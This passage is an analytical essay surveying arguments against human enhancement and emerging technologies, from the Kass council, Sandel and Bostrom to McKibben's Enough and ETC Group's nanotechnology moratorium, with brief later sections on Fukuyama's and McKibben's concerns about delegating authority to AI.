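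The council thought the difference between therapy and enhancement could not settle the moral questions, because doctors disagree about what counts as health and some enhancements, such as vaccines, are plainly good. Fukuyama's regulator would have relied on this distinction, which his own colleagues considered too weak for the purpose. The council took seriously the familiar objections that a technique may be unsafe, give some people an unfair advantage, or put pressure on everyone else to use it, but it did not rest its case on them. It asked what would be troubling about an enhancement that was safe and available to all.

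Part of the council's answer was that people who set out to redesign the body treat as raw material something they did not make and only partly understand. The council thought this attempt at mastery encouraged a false belief that human beings can and should control everything. But it acknowledged that cancer and malaria are also part of nature, and that respect for what nature gives is not enough to decide which parts to accept. This is a large concession, because it makes the worry about mastery a reason for caution but not a basis for forbidding any particular technique.

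The council shared Rifkin's fear that parents would come to see a child made to specification as a product, and it worried that the child might grow up feeling pressure to be what they had paid for. It doubted that doctors would soon be able to design children by inserting genes, because traits such as intelligence depend on many genes and other factors. It thought parents were more likely to select among embryos they had already made, and it noted that clinics were offering sex selection. It discussed behaviour-changing drugs for young children in the same chapter because they also let adults shape a child to their wishes without the child learning anything.

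In its chapter on performance, the council asked whether an achievement still belongs to the person who used a drug to reach it. A runner who trains feels her body change in response to her efforts and understands roughly why, whereas one who takes a muscle-building drug does less to bring about the result and may not understand it. The council objected that the drug makes her partly a bystander to her own improvement. One reply is that athletes do nothing to earn their inborn talents either, and that good shoes and coaching help them too. The council recognised that the boundary is blurred. Its argument is strongest where the activity matters for its own sake, as in sport or music. It is weak where people mainly want the result, as in surgery, where few patients would mind if a pill steadied the surgeon's hand.

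In its discussion of happiness, the council considered the use of beta blockers, a kind of heart drug, to weaken the emotional force of terrible memories. The drugs might spare a rape victim years of torment, but they could also let someone who had done something shameful avoid remorse. The council worried that people's feelings might no longer match their lives.

The chapter on ageing comes close to Fukuyama's view. He told Walker that life extension is desirable for each person but disastrous for society, because new ideas often take hold only after a generation dies. He cited Fidel Castro and Francisco Franco as leaders who stayed in power too long. Walker suggested that the benefits of longer lives might outweigh the harms overall. Fukuyama agreed that people gain skill as they age, but thought much of it becomes rigid. He conceded that there is no political support for dying earlier.

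*Beyond Therapy* did not recommend any law or regulator. The council presented it as public education and left open which enhancements, if any, a government should forbid. The council's *Reproduction and Responsibility* (2004) did propose a few specific prohibitions, including one on trying to conceive a child by any means other than joining an egg and a sperm. That would have banned reproductive cloning without settling the dispute over research. Kass's deepest objections, to mastery and to hollow achievement, had led to hardly any proposals for legislation. They concern attitudes, which a statute can't easily prohibit.

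### Sandel on giftedness

Michael Sandel, a Harvard political philosopher, sat on the same council but was among the seven members who favoured regulated research cloning. In "The Case Against Perfection", a 2004 *Atlantic* article that he later expanded into a book, he objected to enhancement because he saw human abilities as gifts, meaning that nobody is wholly responsible for having them. He thought that people without religious belief could accept this idea.

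Sandel argues that parents learn humility because they cannot choose what their children will be like. If they could, they would become responsible for choosing well, and others might blame them for a disability that is now a matter of luck. A sense of luck also matters between citizens. People share risks through insurance partly because they do not know who will fall ill, and successful people who see their talents as luck have more reason to help others than those who think of themselves as self-made.

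Sandel saw the drive behind genetic enhancement in parents who already fill a child's week with tutors and sports coaching, and he concluded that those parents were wrong too. The philosopher Frances Kamm replied in 2005 that an excessive wish for control may be a fault in a person without making the act wrong; a vain surgeon, for example, may still be right to operate. Her objection does not refute Sandel's account of parenthood, but it makes the account a poor basis for a ban.

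### Bostrom's reply about dignity

Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist philosopher at Oxford, answered the conservatives in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005). He distinguished dignity as the moral status that entitles someone to respect from dignity as a quality that people have to different degrees, such as composure or nobility of character. He saw no reason why an enhanced person should lack either.

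Bostrom observed that people already differ greatly in strength, health and intelligence while living under the same laws. Societies have extended equal moral status to more people over time, and he thought they could extend it to people with altered genes. He also objected to the use of *Brave New World* as an argument against enhancement. Its rulers stunt most of their subjects to keep them docile, so the novel is a warning against reducing people's abilities. Transhumanists want to increase those abilities and let individuals choose.

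The bioconservative answer, drawn from Fukuyama's account of elites, is that laws can protect unequal people only while the powerful are willing to be bound by them. Fukuyama doubted that a genetically distinct upper class would stay willing, and he pointed to aristocracies that took their physical superiority as proof of a right to rule. History also supports Bostrom, because later generations extended the vote to people whom the powerful had considered naturally inferior. Neither precedent settles what would happen if the inferiority were real and large. If the danger is unequal access, though, the natural remedy is to pay for everyone's treatment, so Fukuyama needed a further reason to forbid enhancement. The reason he gave Walker was that no designer could foresee what would follow from altering an emotional makeup that evolved over hundreds of thousands of years.

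Kass's worry about achievement bears on dignity as a quality. In an essay in a volume the council published in 2008, Bostrom suggested that a trait someone deliberately chooses may be more truly theirs than one acquired by chance. This is a fair reply about an adult who takes a drug, but not about embryos, whose parents do the choosing. On embryos, Bostrom answered that children do not choose their genes in any case, and that better health or greater intelligence would give them more options. Kass and Sandel could accept both points and still object, because they were concerned with how the parents would come to regard the child.

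### The reversal test

In "The Reversal Test" (2006), Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord tried to show that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an unjustified preference for the way things are. Psychologists had found this bias when they gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered each a swap. About nine in ten kept what they had received.

Suppose a treatment would raise a population's average intelligence from 100 to 105 on today's IQ scale, and someone thinks the overall effect would be bad. Bostrom and Ord ask that person whether a fall to 95 would also be bad. Almost everyone thinks it would. An objector who agrees must believe that 100 is better than the values on either side of it, which would be a remarkable coincidence. That could be true, but the objector needs to explain why. If the objector can't, Bostrom and Ord consider status quo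 bias the likely cause of the objection.

They also devised a harder version, the double reversal test. In this test, a pollutant in the water would lower intelligence, but a permanent treatment exactly cancels the effect. Years later the water clears. If the pollutant lowers intelligence by five points and the treatment raises it by five, the averages are as follows:

| Stage | Effect of pollutant | Effect of treatment | Average IQ |
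|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the pollution | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Pollution, no treatment | −5 | 0 | 95 |
| Pollution and treatment | −5 | +5 | 100 |
| Water clears | 0 | +5 | 105 |

Most people would want the treatment while the water was polluted. When the water clears, keeping the average at 100 would require undoing the treatment, deliberately making people less intelligent than they would otherwise be, and few would favour that. Bostrom and Ord argue that if an average of 105 is acceptable then, there is a strong reason to think it would have been good to aim for it at the start.

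An objector can give several answers without being biased. The most familiar is that evolution has already found a good balance. Fukuyama made a version of this argument to Walker, imagining governments that bred people to be more compliant and thereby lost the risk-taking that innovation depends on. Bostrom and Ord had already answered the appeal to evolution, arguing that evolution favours reproduction rather than a good life, and that conditions have changed. A larger brain once used scarce food and made birth more dangerous, but many people now have plenty to eat and access to caesarean sections. Their reply works well for intelligence but less well for emotional traits, where it's unclear what an improvement would be.

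Medical risk provides a better defence. In an invented example, losing five points does 12 units of harm, gaining five brings 10 units of benefit, the social disruption of a brighter population does 4 units of harm, and the treatment's risk counts as 8 units of harm. In polluted water the treatment is worth 12 − 8 = 4, so people should take it. Once the water clears, they have already run the risk, and keeping the extra five points is worth 10 − 4 = 6. In a society that never had the pollution, the treatment is worth 10 − 4 − 8 = −2, so people should refuse it. Someone who reasons this way can make all three choices consistently, passing the double reversal test while still opposing enhancement. However, this opposition lasts only until the treatment becomes safe, so it supports a moratorium rather than a permanent ban.

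Sandel and Kass can answer the reversal test differently. The test applies to claims about overall consequences, and they objected mainly to the effect on the relationship between parents and children and to the attitude behind the choice. Sandel could agree that a world with an average IQ of 105 would be better and still think that parents should not choose the extra points for their children. This protects the argument from the test but narrows it, because he can no longer say that a more intelligent population would be bad.

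### Joy and intelligent machines

Joy had little influence on these arguments. Kass began making his three decades before Joy's essay, and Fukuyama had linked biotechnology to the end of history by 1999. The arguments also do not depend on self-replication, since in the two men's view an enhanced child would threaten equality or family life even if the technology could not spread out of control.

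In the first chapter of *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama discussed Joy's fear that self-copying nanomachines might destroy their makers. He considered such threats the easiest to deal with because they are so obvious. People take precautions when they see that a machine may kill them, and he thought humanity's record of controlling its machines had been reasonable so far. He treated physical catastrophe, which Joy feared most, as something governments already knew how to handle. Biotechnology worried him more because its harms would arrive together with benefits that people want.

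Other conservatives doubted that machines could have minds. *The New Atlantis*, a journal founded in 2003 in which Kass and others published their case against enhancement, ran several articles on the subject. In its first issue, the political scientist Charles Rubin criticised Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, who had also alarmed Joy, for wanting to leave the human body behind. Mark Halpern, in "The Trouble with the Turing Test" (2006), attacked Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. Halpern argued that people assume other humans think because they are the same kind of creature, not because of how they converse. Ari Schulman, in "Why Minds Are Not Like Computers" (2009), added that engineers build computers in separate layers so that a program can run on different hardware, and that nobody had shown the brain to be divided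 this way.

Kass took a related view in a 2007 lecture, "Keeping Life Human", where he rejected the claim that a physical account of the brain makes the idea of a soul unnecessary. By soul he meant the powers of a living body, such as awareness and desire, not a ghost inside it. On that view, there is little reason to expect a computer to have desires, because it has no life to maintain. But a machine without desires or any other inner life could still do great harm if people put it in charge of something important.

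Fukuyama came to see the danger in much this way. Early in 2025 he still shared the older doubts, telling Walker that the Turing test was "ridiculous" and that one of the biggest unproven assumptions there is was the idea that the brain is a "wet computer" which becomes conscious at sufficient scale. He borrowed an example from the writer Robert Wright, in which a robot with a heat sensor pulls its hand from a flame without feeling pain, to show that behaviour alone does not reveal an inner life. These were reasons to deny machines Factor X, and therefore rights. When Walker pressed him on politics, Fukuyama said that the big issue would be power, and whether people would let machines make life-and-death decisions, as he suspected they would.

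A few months later Fukuyama went further. In an essay whose opening appears in RealClearBooks' *Delegation and Destruction* (2025), he wrote that he had "come to better appreciate the real dangers" after learning more about AI. The headline called AI's existential threat to humanity real, according to a reader's comment in Persuasion, which published the essay. Drawing on the study of organisations, Fukuyama wrote that every organisation has to delegate authority and, in doing so, risks losing control of those who act for it. The summary of his podcast episode *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation* gives his forecast as "We are going to delegate too much authority to machines."

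He had been thinking about delegation since the late 1990s, when he studied how the US Army gives junior officers freedom to decide. He explained to Walker that the right amount of authority depends on the ability of the people who receive it. The Federal Reserve can trust its economists with complicated judgements, while airport security staff need simple rules. The same principle suggests why people might lose control of AI even if the machines never rebel. As AI systems become more capable, organisations have better reason to hand more decisions over to them.

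One of the readers, Jerry Kaplan, called the headline "a wild exaggeration". He wrote that AI systems want nothing and cannot go rogue in the ordinary sense, so the real danger is malicious people who use them. That is a good objection to stories about vengeful computers, but Fukuyama's argument requires only that a machine have authority and poor judgement. Kaplan also thought that AI agents were "pretty much nowhere yet" and that only a fool would let one sign contracts. By 2026, Fukuyama was asking the programming agent Claude Code to add features to his own software and had forgotten much of the coding he used to know, he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk.

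Fukuyama remained sceptical about what intelligence can do. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, Fukuyama (2025) described Silicon Valley as a place that worships geniuses and denied that AI could build a new society by itself. He gave Mounk the example of Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh, where engineers know what a good water supply looks like, but criminal gangs profit from the existing one and the government is too weak to stop them. A brilliant machine would have no way around these obstacles. This scepticism separates him from the many AI risk advocates who fear a superintelligence that could outwit everyone, even where he shares their alarm.

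Fukuyama's confidence in the state had weakened more than his doubts about machines had. In 2002 he had cited a series of technologies that governments had brought under control. In 2026 he told Mounk that AI would take many office jobs and concentrate wealth in a few companies, and that it was "not clear" governments would have the power to control them. That June, Persuasion published *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), by Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI. Such a treaty would not remove the danger Fukuyama had described, because people can delegate too much to machines that fall well short of superintelligence.

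## Bill McKibben's argument for stopping at "enough"

Bill McKibben asked for more restraint than the other critics of human enhancement did. In *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age* (2003), he took on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together, as Joy had, and asked people to stop short in all three. In a comment printed with the publisher's description of the book, Joy called it a must-read and wrote that these technologies "clearly threaten our civilization and even our species."

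McKibben was worried about designer babies before Joy's essay appeared, so Joy's influence is easier to see in the concerns McKibben added later. *Germline Warfare*, a review in The Nation, says McKibben partly followed Joy in fearing what the three technologies might do in combination. But unlike Joy, who mainly feared an accident or an attack, McKibben mainly feared that the technologies would work as promised.

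McKibben had made his name with *The End of Nature* (1989), an early book on global warming for general readers. It argued that by changing the weather, people had deprived nature of its independence and so of its meaning. *Enough* makes a similar argument about human beings. McKibben asked whether an engineered person could find life meaningful, while Fukuyama worried about equal rights.

### The engineered child

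McKibben thought that technology had long been removing sources of meaning. Cars, for instance, had pulled people out of their local communities, and television had cut them off from their neighbours. He didn't propose to undo any of this, but he thought it had left people with little except their individual selves to give life meaning, and that germline modification would take that away too.

In *Enough*, McKibben imagined a sixteen-year-old girl who feels happy without knowing why. She may be falling in love, or a gene that her parents bought may be raising her serotonin. If they also bought her extra intelligence, she can't be sure that even her doubts are her own. McKibben, a keen runner, wrote that running would have lost its meaning for him if his parents had altered his body to make him faster.

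In their exchange *Random Genes vs. Designer Kids*, McKibben and the science writer Ronald Bailey disagreed about whether shaping children through their genes differs from the ways parents already shape them. McKibben argued that growing up includes rebelling against one's upbringing, and that nobody can rebel against the proteins their cells produce. A person who dislikes the effect of Prozac can stop taking it, but an engineered gene with the same effect would last for life and pass to the grandchildren.

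Many reviewers attacked this part of the book. According to The Kurzweil Library's *My Son, the Robot* (2003), Slate's reviewer called it naive about genetic determinism, the belief that genes fix what a person becomes. Talbott (2003), who also opposed genetic engineering, made the most damaging criticism in *Me and My Double Helixes*, arguing that McKibben's argument undermines itself. If an altered gene turns a child into a robot, so does an unaltered one, because nobody can rebel against the proteins it produces either. Chessa (2004), reviewing *Enough* in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, added that people already know that genes influence their talents and don't suffer much from knowing it.

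McKibben had conceded in the book that genes probably don't work as simply as scientists once supposed, but he insisted that they still matter a great deal, citing estimates that heredity explains half or more of the variation in intelligence. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks genes do nothing, but it doesn't answer Talbott, since heredity influences everyone. The girl of sixteen differs from other people because somebody chose her genes for a purpose.

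Chessa thought McKibben had missed the chance to build on that difference. Finn Bowring, who reviewed *Enough* for The Independent, suggested how he might have done it. Parents who had paid for the genes of an Olympic athlete might not let the child take up music instead. This argument doesn't depend on genetic determinism, since it would hold even if the genes had no effect, provided the parents believed they did. But the harm then comes from how the parents behave, much as Kass and Sandel had said, and the argument doesn't support McKibben's claim that the girl could never know her own mind.

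Bailey proposed that parents may choose genes for a child if a reasonable person would consent to having them. He thought anyone would accept a stronger immune system or protection from severe depression, which seems right. But McKibben took an example from Gregory Stock, who promoted genetic engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which devout parents want a child even more religious than they are. Reasonable people disagree about whether to be devout, so Bailey's test gives no answer in the kind of case that troubled McKibben most.

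### A race between parents

McKibben also argued that parents who would rather leave their embryos alone might modify them because other parents were doing it. Margaret Atwood, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, compared this to keeping up with the Joneses, with each new crop of babies making the last one out of date. In a 2019 Democracy Now! interview, *Climate Change, Artificial Intelligence & Genetic Engineering Threaten to Destroy Humanity*, McKibben imagined parents who buy upgrades for a first child and return five years later to find that $5,000 now buys twice as much, which makes the elder child an old model. Norgaard (2004), in *Posthuman Enough?*, noted that even Lee Silver, who thought enhancement inevitable, accepted that it could become a race nobody wins.

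In a hypothetical example of the trap, two families are each deciding whether to modify an embryo. For each family, the expense and medical risk count as a loss of 2 units. If only one family does it, its child gains 5 units in the competition for university places and jobs, and the other child loses 5. If both do it, neither child gets ahead. The table gives the result for one family.

| | Other family refuses | Other family modifies |
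|---|---:|---:|
| This family refuses | 0 | −5 |
| This family modifies | 5 − 2 = 3 | −2 |

Each family is better off modifying, whatever the other does. If the other family does not modify, modifying yields 3 instead of 0, and if the other family does, modifying yields −2 instead of −5. Both families therefore modify and end up with −2, although both would have had 0 if neither had modified. A ban that bound them equally would help them both.

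This is a good reply to one of Bailey's arguments. In Reason's *Enough Already*, he told people who disliked the technology to refuse it and leave everyone else free to choose. But a family that refuses alone loses 5 in the table. McKibben expected the pressure to go beyond competition for jobs. Oregon State University's *Discussion Questions for McKibben Introduction, Chapters 1 and 2* includes a discussion point on why people might come to regard a refusal to modify as something like child abuse.

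But the table depends on two assumptions about genes and traits. One is that only a child's rank matters. That may be roughly true of height, but it is false of resistance to cancer, which is worth having even if everyone else has it. If the modification also brings 4 units of benefit regardless of what others do, two families that both modify end up with 4 − 2 = 2 each, so both are better off. Bailey's favourite examples were of this kind.

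The other assumption is that the modification works. Suppose that it succeeds with probability *p*, independently for each child. Modifying alone is then worth 5*p* − 2, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.4. If the other family modifies, a family loses 5*p* on average by refusing and 2 by modifying, so the threshold is again 0.4. If the chance of success were one in four, well-informed parents would never start. For intelligence, which depends on many genes, the real chance in 2003 was far too low for a race. But parents act on what they believe, and a clinic with good advertising could start a race in which every family pays for a modification that doesn't work. Atwood recalled the book's account of two artists in California who opened a mock gene boutique, complete with brochures, and received a flood of serious enquiries.

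Norgaard pointed out that countries could fall into the same trap, since each would feel threatened if another began to breed cleverer people or fearless soldiers. He concluded that only a worldwide agreement would work, and that it would be harder to reach than one within the United States. Although he admitted that a small genetics laboratory is easier to hide than a nuclear plant, he rejected Silver's view that enforcement would be draconian or impossible, because societies punish doctors and company directors who break rules in private.

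### Medicine, and what should stop

In *Design-a-kid*, McKibben (2003) approved of ordinary gene therapy, whose changes children do not inherit, and of screening embryos so that couples could avoid passing on cystic fibrosis or early-onset Alzheimer's disease. He would permit research cloning for stem cells once safeguards prevented anyone from bringing a clone to birth, and he had signed the Center for Genetics and Society's letter asking for a moratorium until then. Bowring's summary of the book adds limited use of nanotechnology to what McKibben would allow, and lists four things he would stop: germline modification, the birth of human clones, attempts to conquer death, and self-copying nanomachines.

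The difficult case is a germline change that would cure a disease. McKibben had lost a childhood friend, Kathy, to cystic fibrosis, and he asked himself whether he would have used germline engineering to save her. He feared that clinics would start with lungs and go on to brains and tempers. He saw no clear line between repair and improvement, such as between preventing dwarfism and adding height to a child who would otherwise be short. He also doubted that anyone could police such a line in thousands of fertility clinics. Salon's review *Faster! Stronger! Less human!* (2003) replied that a society can draw a line where it likes, as abortion law does between the third month and the eighth.

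McKibben was less strict about embryo screening. As Chessa noticed, he admitted that the line between a disease and a merely unwelcome trait is unclear there too, yet he thought society could manage it. So the unclear line can't be his only reason for rejecting germline repair. He could have said that a rule against altering embryos is simple to state, and that screening only lets parents choose among unaltered embryos they have conceived. Such a rule would disadvantage the rare couples who cannot produce a healthy embryo.

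### Assemblers and robots

McKibben divided nanotechnology the same way he divided genetics. He compared work on nanomaterials to ordinary gene therapy, and the assembler, the self-copying machine of Drexler's molecular manufacturing, to germline engineering. He discussed the danger that such machines might run out of control, but he was also troubled by what would happen if they worked as intended, because people might have no work left to do and no illness to overcome. He thought people find meaning by struggling against limits, as a runner does near the end of a marathon. He thought immortality would remove the last limit, and with it any reason to do something now rather than later.

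Bailey answered that enhanced climbers would look for harder mountains, and that anyone who found endless life empty could give it up. The point about climbers is sound for moderate improvements, but it's less convincing for a machine that can do everything, because harder challenges don't help a person whose work nobody needs.

Nanotechnologists had a more basic complaint. In Semiconductor Digest's *McKibben misses opportunity by focusing on nonexistent 'bots'* (2004), the reviewer objected that *Enough* never told readers that many researchers doubted assemblers could exist. McKibben quoted an unnamed enthusiast who wanted tiny robots to replace the circulation of the blood, as though he were typical of the field, but passed over real projects such as a scaffold of nanofibres to help nerves regrow. The complaint is justified, though it doesn't refute the argument about meaning, which McKibben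 could have put conditionally: if assemblers can be built, people should not build them. But a halt to assemblers would not have affected any nanotechnology product then on sale, and the reviewer was right that those products were the ones a critic could examine.

### Societies that refused

Enthusiasts often told McKibben that nobody could stop these technologies because people always push past their limits. He described a 1999 conference where Max More, a leader of a transhumanist group called the Extropians, read a letter telling Mother Nature that people would now amend the constitution she had given them. McKibben agreed that people have this drive, but he said that beavers have it too, since they rush to repair a dam when they hear trickling water. He thought people were set apart by their ability to decide not to build the dam, and his examples of such restraint were the Sabbath and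 Thoreau, whom Joy had also quoted.

*Enough* offers three main historical examples of technological restraint. In the early 15th century the Chinese admiral Zheng He led a fleet of about 300 ships on at least seven voyages, reaching as far as Arabia and Somalia. The emperors then had the fleet burned and made building a boat with more than two masts a capital offence. In the 17th century Japan's Tokugawa rulers outlawed firearms. The Amish, a Christian community in North America, still consider each new technology together and reject those they think would harm them, including telephones in the home.

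China and Japan show that a government can suppress a useful technology, but they are poor evidence that a free people would choose to. Bailey pointed out that Japan's warrior class had every reason to keep guns away from peasants, and McKibben himself admitted, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *'Please, sir, could I have less?'*, that only authoritarian governments had had much success in refusing progress. Neither country stopped others from advancing. Europeans kept building ocean-going ships, and American warships forced Japan open in the 1850s. If McKibben was right about the race between parents, and Norgaard about the race between countries, one society's refusal would not be enough.

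The Amish are better evidence that a society can limit its technology, because they choose without an emperor and by standards they can explain. Bailey cited them in support of his own position, since they leave their neighbours alone and any member may leave. But the whole Amish community, rather than each family, decides whether to allow the telephone. McKibben thought such choices should be made this way, though he needed it to work on a much larger scale.

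McKibben's best examples, in the *Design-a-kid* essay, were dams. The conservationist John Muir lost his fight against a dam at Hetch Hetchy in California, but later campaigners kept dams out of the Grand Canyon. In 1999 the US government removed a working hydroelectric dam in Maine so that fish could return. These were public decisions in a democracy, and people gave up real benefits. However, the campaigners only had to protect particular rivers, while a ban on germline modification would need to hold in every clinic.

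### Enough for whom?

Richard Jones, a British physicist who worked on nanotechnology, was surprised by how much of McKibben's book he agreed with, and he too disliked the idea of trading humanity for a posthuman future. But in *Not Enough (Yet)*, he disagreed with McKibben that the world already had the technology it needed. He cited the scientist Vaclav Smil's estimate that farming without artificial fertiliser could feed only 40 per cent of the world's population on current average diets, or half of it on frugal ones. Because making fertiliser uses a great deal of fossil fuel, Jones thought people could not keep relying on the present technology, even though they could not give it up yet. He thought they would need cleaner energy and better medicine, and he expected nanotechnology to help with both.

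McKibben had partly answered this in the book. He wrote that curing the sick and feeding the hungry were possible with present means or with the "steady, foreseeable, noncontroversial progress of science and medicine". He was therefore not, as Jones suggested, asking for an end to research. Solar power has since given some support to both McKibben and Jones. The cheap panels that McKibben now campaigns for took years of further engineering, as Jones would have expected, but they did not require redesigning human beings.

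The reviewer in The Nation sympathised with McKibben but found mistakes in his genetics, such as the phrase "a single base pair of genes" (base pairs are the small units that make up a gene). A more important, political criticism was that McKibben hoped to change people's minds but said little about the companies and universities that were patenting genes, although any actual limit would have to overcome them. After a speech, the reviewer also asked him whether people might re-engineer their own species to be less destructive. McKibben granted that someone could make a case for replacing human beings, but said he found them a "sweet, interesting, intriguing species" with room to improve within their biological limits. Much of the book depends on this answer, which expresses affection more than it makes an argument.

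Norgaard admiringly compared the book to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's attack on pesticides. But he thought Fukuyama had handled several of the arguments better, and he regretted that McKibben offered no vision of the future to compete with the posthuman one, a lack McKibben himself had acknowledged. McKibben relied on democratic politics to set the limits but, like Joy, proposed no law covering all three technologies.

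### Climate, then artificial intelligence

*Enough* did not lead to a campaign of its own. In the late 2000s McKibben, the restraint campaigner closest to Joy, helped to found 350.org, which grew into a global climate organisation. In *Switch to the Sun*, McKibben (2026) recalled deciding at the failed UN climate talks in Copenhagen in 2009 that governments would not agree to act until a larger movement demanded it. He spent the following years building that movement to stop fossil fuels.

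McKibben had not changed his mind about the other technologies. *Falter* (2019) is mostly about climate change but returns to genetic engineering and artificial intelligence. He told Democracy Now! that these technologies could end human nature, just as climate change could end nature. By then a scientist in China had produced the first gene-edited babies, and McKibben repeated his earlier argument about the child who can't tell whether her cheerfulness is her own. He recommended nonviolent resistance to both technologies, according to Kirkus Reviews (2019).

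Intelligent machines have a smaller role in *Enough* than in *Falter*. In *Enough*, McKibben described a future in which they surpassed the human brain and took people's place, which the Christian Science Monitor's reviewer found unconvincing. He also quoted leading researchers to show why they should not decide such things alone, including Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, who said that democracy works badly when issues are too complicated for laymen. In *Falter*, McKibben worried about jobs, and about computers so much cleverer than people that they might keep people as pets. He asked what people needed badly enough to run the risk. He thought climate change did not justify it, because human engineers had already built good solar panels and batteries.

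In March 2023, several AI researchers and public figures called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. McKibben supported them the same day in *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient* and went further, hoping to shut the technology down before it did deep damage. He looked back on *Enough* as a book about artificial intelligence and its "companion technologies", though its main subject in 2003 had been germline engineering. He also addressed the best case for hurrying, that AI had worked out protein structures and would speed up the search for drugs. He accepted that some people might die waiting for slower methods, but thought avoiding a risk of extinction justified the delay, since humanity otherwise has plenty of time.

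By autumn 2026 McKibben was using the AI risk advocates' argument as well as his own. In *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation*, McKibben (2026) credited local opponents of data centres and AI company staff who had spoken out with creating a new political opening. Third Act, a group for people over 60 that he co-founded, had joined the data centre protests. He called a data centre a device for burning natural gas, and thought Bernie Sanders might have been right to demand a moratorium on AI development. Three weeks later, in *A human environmentalism*, McKibben (2026) wrote that the chance of billions of deaths was a good reason to "pull the plug" while people still could. He took his estimates of that chance from people in the industry and did not try to explain how an AI might kill everyone.

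Most of that essay is about meaning. McKibben described AI programs that produce imitation *New Yorker* cartoons, and quoted leading mathematicians who had protested that AI was solving their problems without developing the understanding that years of training give. The objection about genetic determinism does not apply here, because he was no longer claiming that anything controls a person from within. But his own example from 2023 raises a different problem. He had said that people run marathons for the sake of running, although a car would be faster. If cars have not spoiled running, AI need not spoil drawing or mathematics for people who love them. The mathematicians' protest suggests a partial answer, which is that a profession also needs students and a reason to train them, and may lose both when a machine supplies the results.

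*We Need a Human Environmentalism to Fight AI's Assault on Meaning* (McKibben, 2026), a reprinted essay, calls for a movement against AI's intrusion. According to its summary, McKibben ended by asking people to make technology serve humanity or else contain it, if they still can. He told his readers that the essay was a digression he would not often repeat. On 23 November, after UN climate talks in Turkey had collapsed, he was writing about solar power again.

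## ETC Group's call for a nanotechnology moratorium

ETC Group, the farm campaign that had fought Terminator seeds, worried about as many technologies as McKibben did, but it also asked governments to stop specific activities. In July 2002 it called for a halt to commercial production of new nanomaterials. Six months later it added that molecular manufacturing must not proceed "even in the laboratory" until society had understood and assessed it. Unlike a limit on products, this would have kept scientists from continuing to learn about the technology, which brought it much closer to what Joy meant by relinquishment.

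### From ground rules to a halt

ETC Group took up nanotechnology partly because Pat Mooney, who ran the group from Winnipeg, thought it had started too late on biotechnology and did not want to repeat the mistake. In 1987, under its old name, RAFI, the group had gathered activists at Bogève, France, to prepare for the coming fight over biotechnology. Mooney later concluded that they should have started by 1980 or even earlier.

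Mooney began writing *The ETC Century* in the winter of 1998–99 and finished editing it in August 2000, but it wasn't published until April 2001. ETC stands for erosion, technology and concentration. According to RAFI's press release *The "ETC" Century* (2001), Mooney argued that languages and ecosystems were disappearing just as powerful new technologies came under the control of fewer and larger companies.

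Mooney took a fairly moderate position on nanotechnology in *The ETC Century*. He wrote that "we are not suggesting that this field of research should be abandoned", and asked society to set ground rules before commercial pressure grew too strong. But he also wrote that only a fundamentally just society could be trusted with nanotechnology, and that such a society might not need to take the risk. Anyone who accepts that and doubts that a just society exists has a reason to stop the field altogether, so Mooney's argument already contained a case for the harder position the group later took.

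Evidence about nanoparticles seems to have prompted the first call for a moratorium. In March 2002, scientists from Rice University in Texas told a meeting at the US Environmental Protection Agency that nanoparticles were accumulating in the livers of laboratory animals. ETC Group called for its moratorium four months later. In January 2003, ETC Group's *The Big Down*, an 80-page report, extended the case from particles to everything people might one day do with atoms.

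### Four steps down

*The Big Down* divides nanotechnology into four overlapping steps, beginning with the bulk production of nanoparticles. About 140 companies were already making them for sunscreens, paints and stain-resistant cloth. A substance can behave differently when its particles are small enough. Zinc oxide, for example, turns from white to transparent. ETC Group complained that regulators who had approved a substance in its ordinary form did not test it again at the nanoscale.

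Mark Wiesner, an engineer at Rice, feared that bacteria might absorb nanoparticles and carry them into the food chain. He also asked whether carbon nanotubes, which are long and thin like asbestos fibres, might be "the next asbestos". Nanotubes mostly clumped together, which made them less dangerous to breathe, but researchers were looking for ways to separate them.

The evidence was thin on both sides. Researchers in Warsaw put soot containing nanotubes into the windpipes of guinea pigs, found no measurable inflammation after four weeks, and concluded that working with such soot was unlikely to carry any health risk. ETC Group replied that smoking would pass the same test, which is a good reply because asbestos and tobacco can take decades to cause disease. But its own case rested on a few preliminary findings and the lack of research. Vicki Colvin, who directed a nanotechnology centre at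 Rice, said her colleagues had been stunned to find no toxicology studies devoted to synthetic nanomaterials. That is a strong reason to test a new material before selling it, but the moratorium would have held back even a particle that had passed its tests until governments had evaluated the whole field.

The next step is nanofabrication, in which chemists design molecules that assemble themselves into circuits or sensors still too small to see. The group had little to add here beyond pointing out that medical devices of this kind would come into close contact with the body and calling the perils unknown.

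Molecular manufacturing is the third step, and Drexler's scheme for it depends on machines that copy themselves. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a machine that placed one atom a second would need roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years to assemble a gram, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. Drexler's solution was to have the machines build more machines first. In his example, each copy takes 1,000 seconds to make, so one machine becomes about 69 billion (2³⁶) in ten hours. In less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth. The term "grey goo" refers to this process when it cannot be stopped.

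*The Big Down* quotes that passage but omits the end of Drexler's sentence, where he noted that the machines would have run out of chemicals long before. The omission makes the danger look more certain than Drexler did. But the report presents the scientific objections fairly. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, had called self-copying mechanical nanobots "simply not possible in our world", and the Harvard chemist George Whitesides said that nobody knew how to design such a machine at any size.

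ETC Group answered that it would be "bad science" to dismiss research with so much money and so many companies behind it. It counted about 7,700 scientific references to "nano" in 2001, up from about 200 in 1987, and put worldwide research spending at about $4 billion a year. But these figures cover the whole field, most of which had nothing to do with assemblers. They are good evidence that nanomaterials would become a large industry, but almost no evidence about whether Drexler was right.

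The group also saw dangers in molecular manufacturing besides runaway copying. Invisible machines could spy on people. Enthusiasts might also try to use them to repair the ozone layer or clean the oceans, which would let industry avoid the underlying problem of overconsumption and waste.

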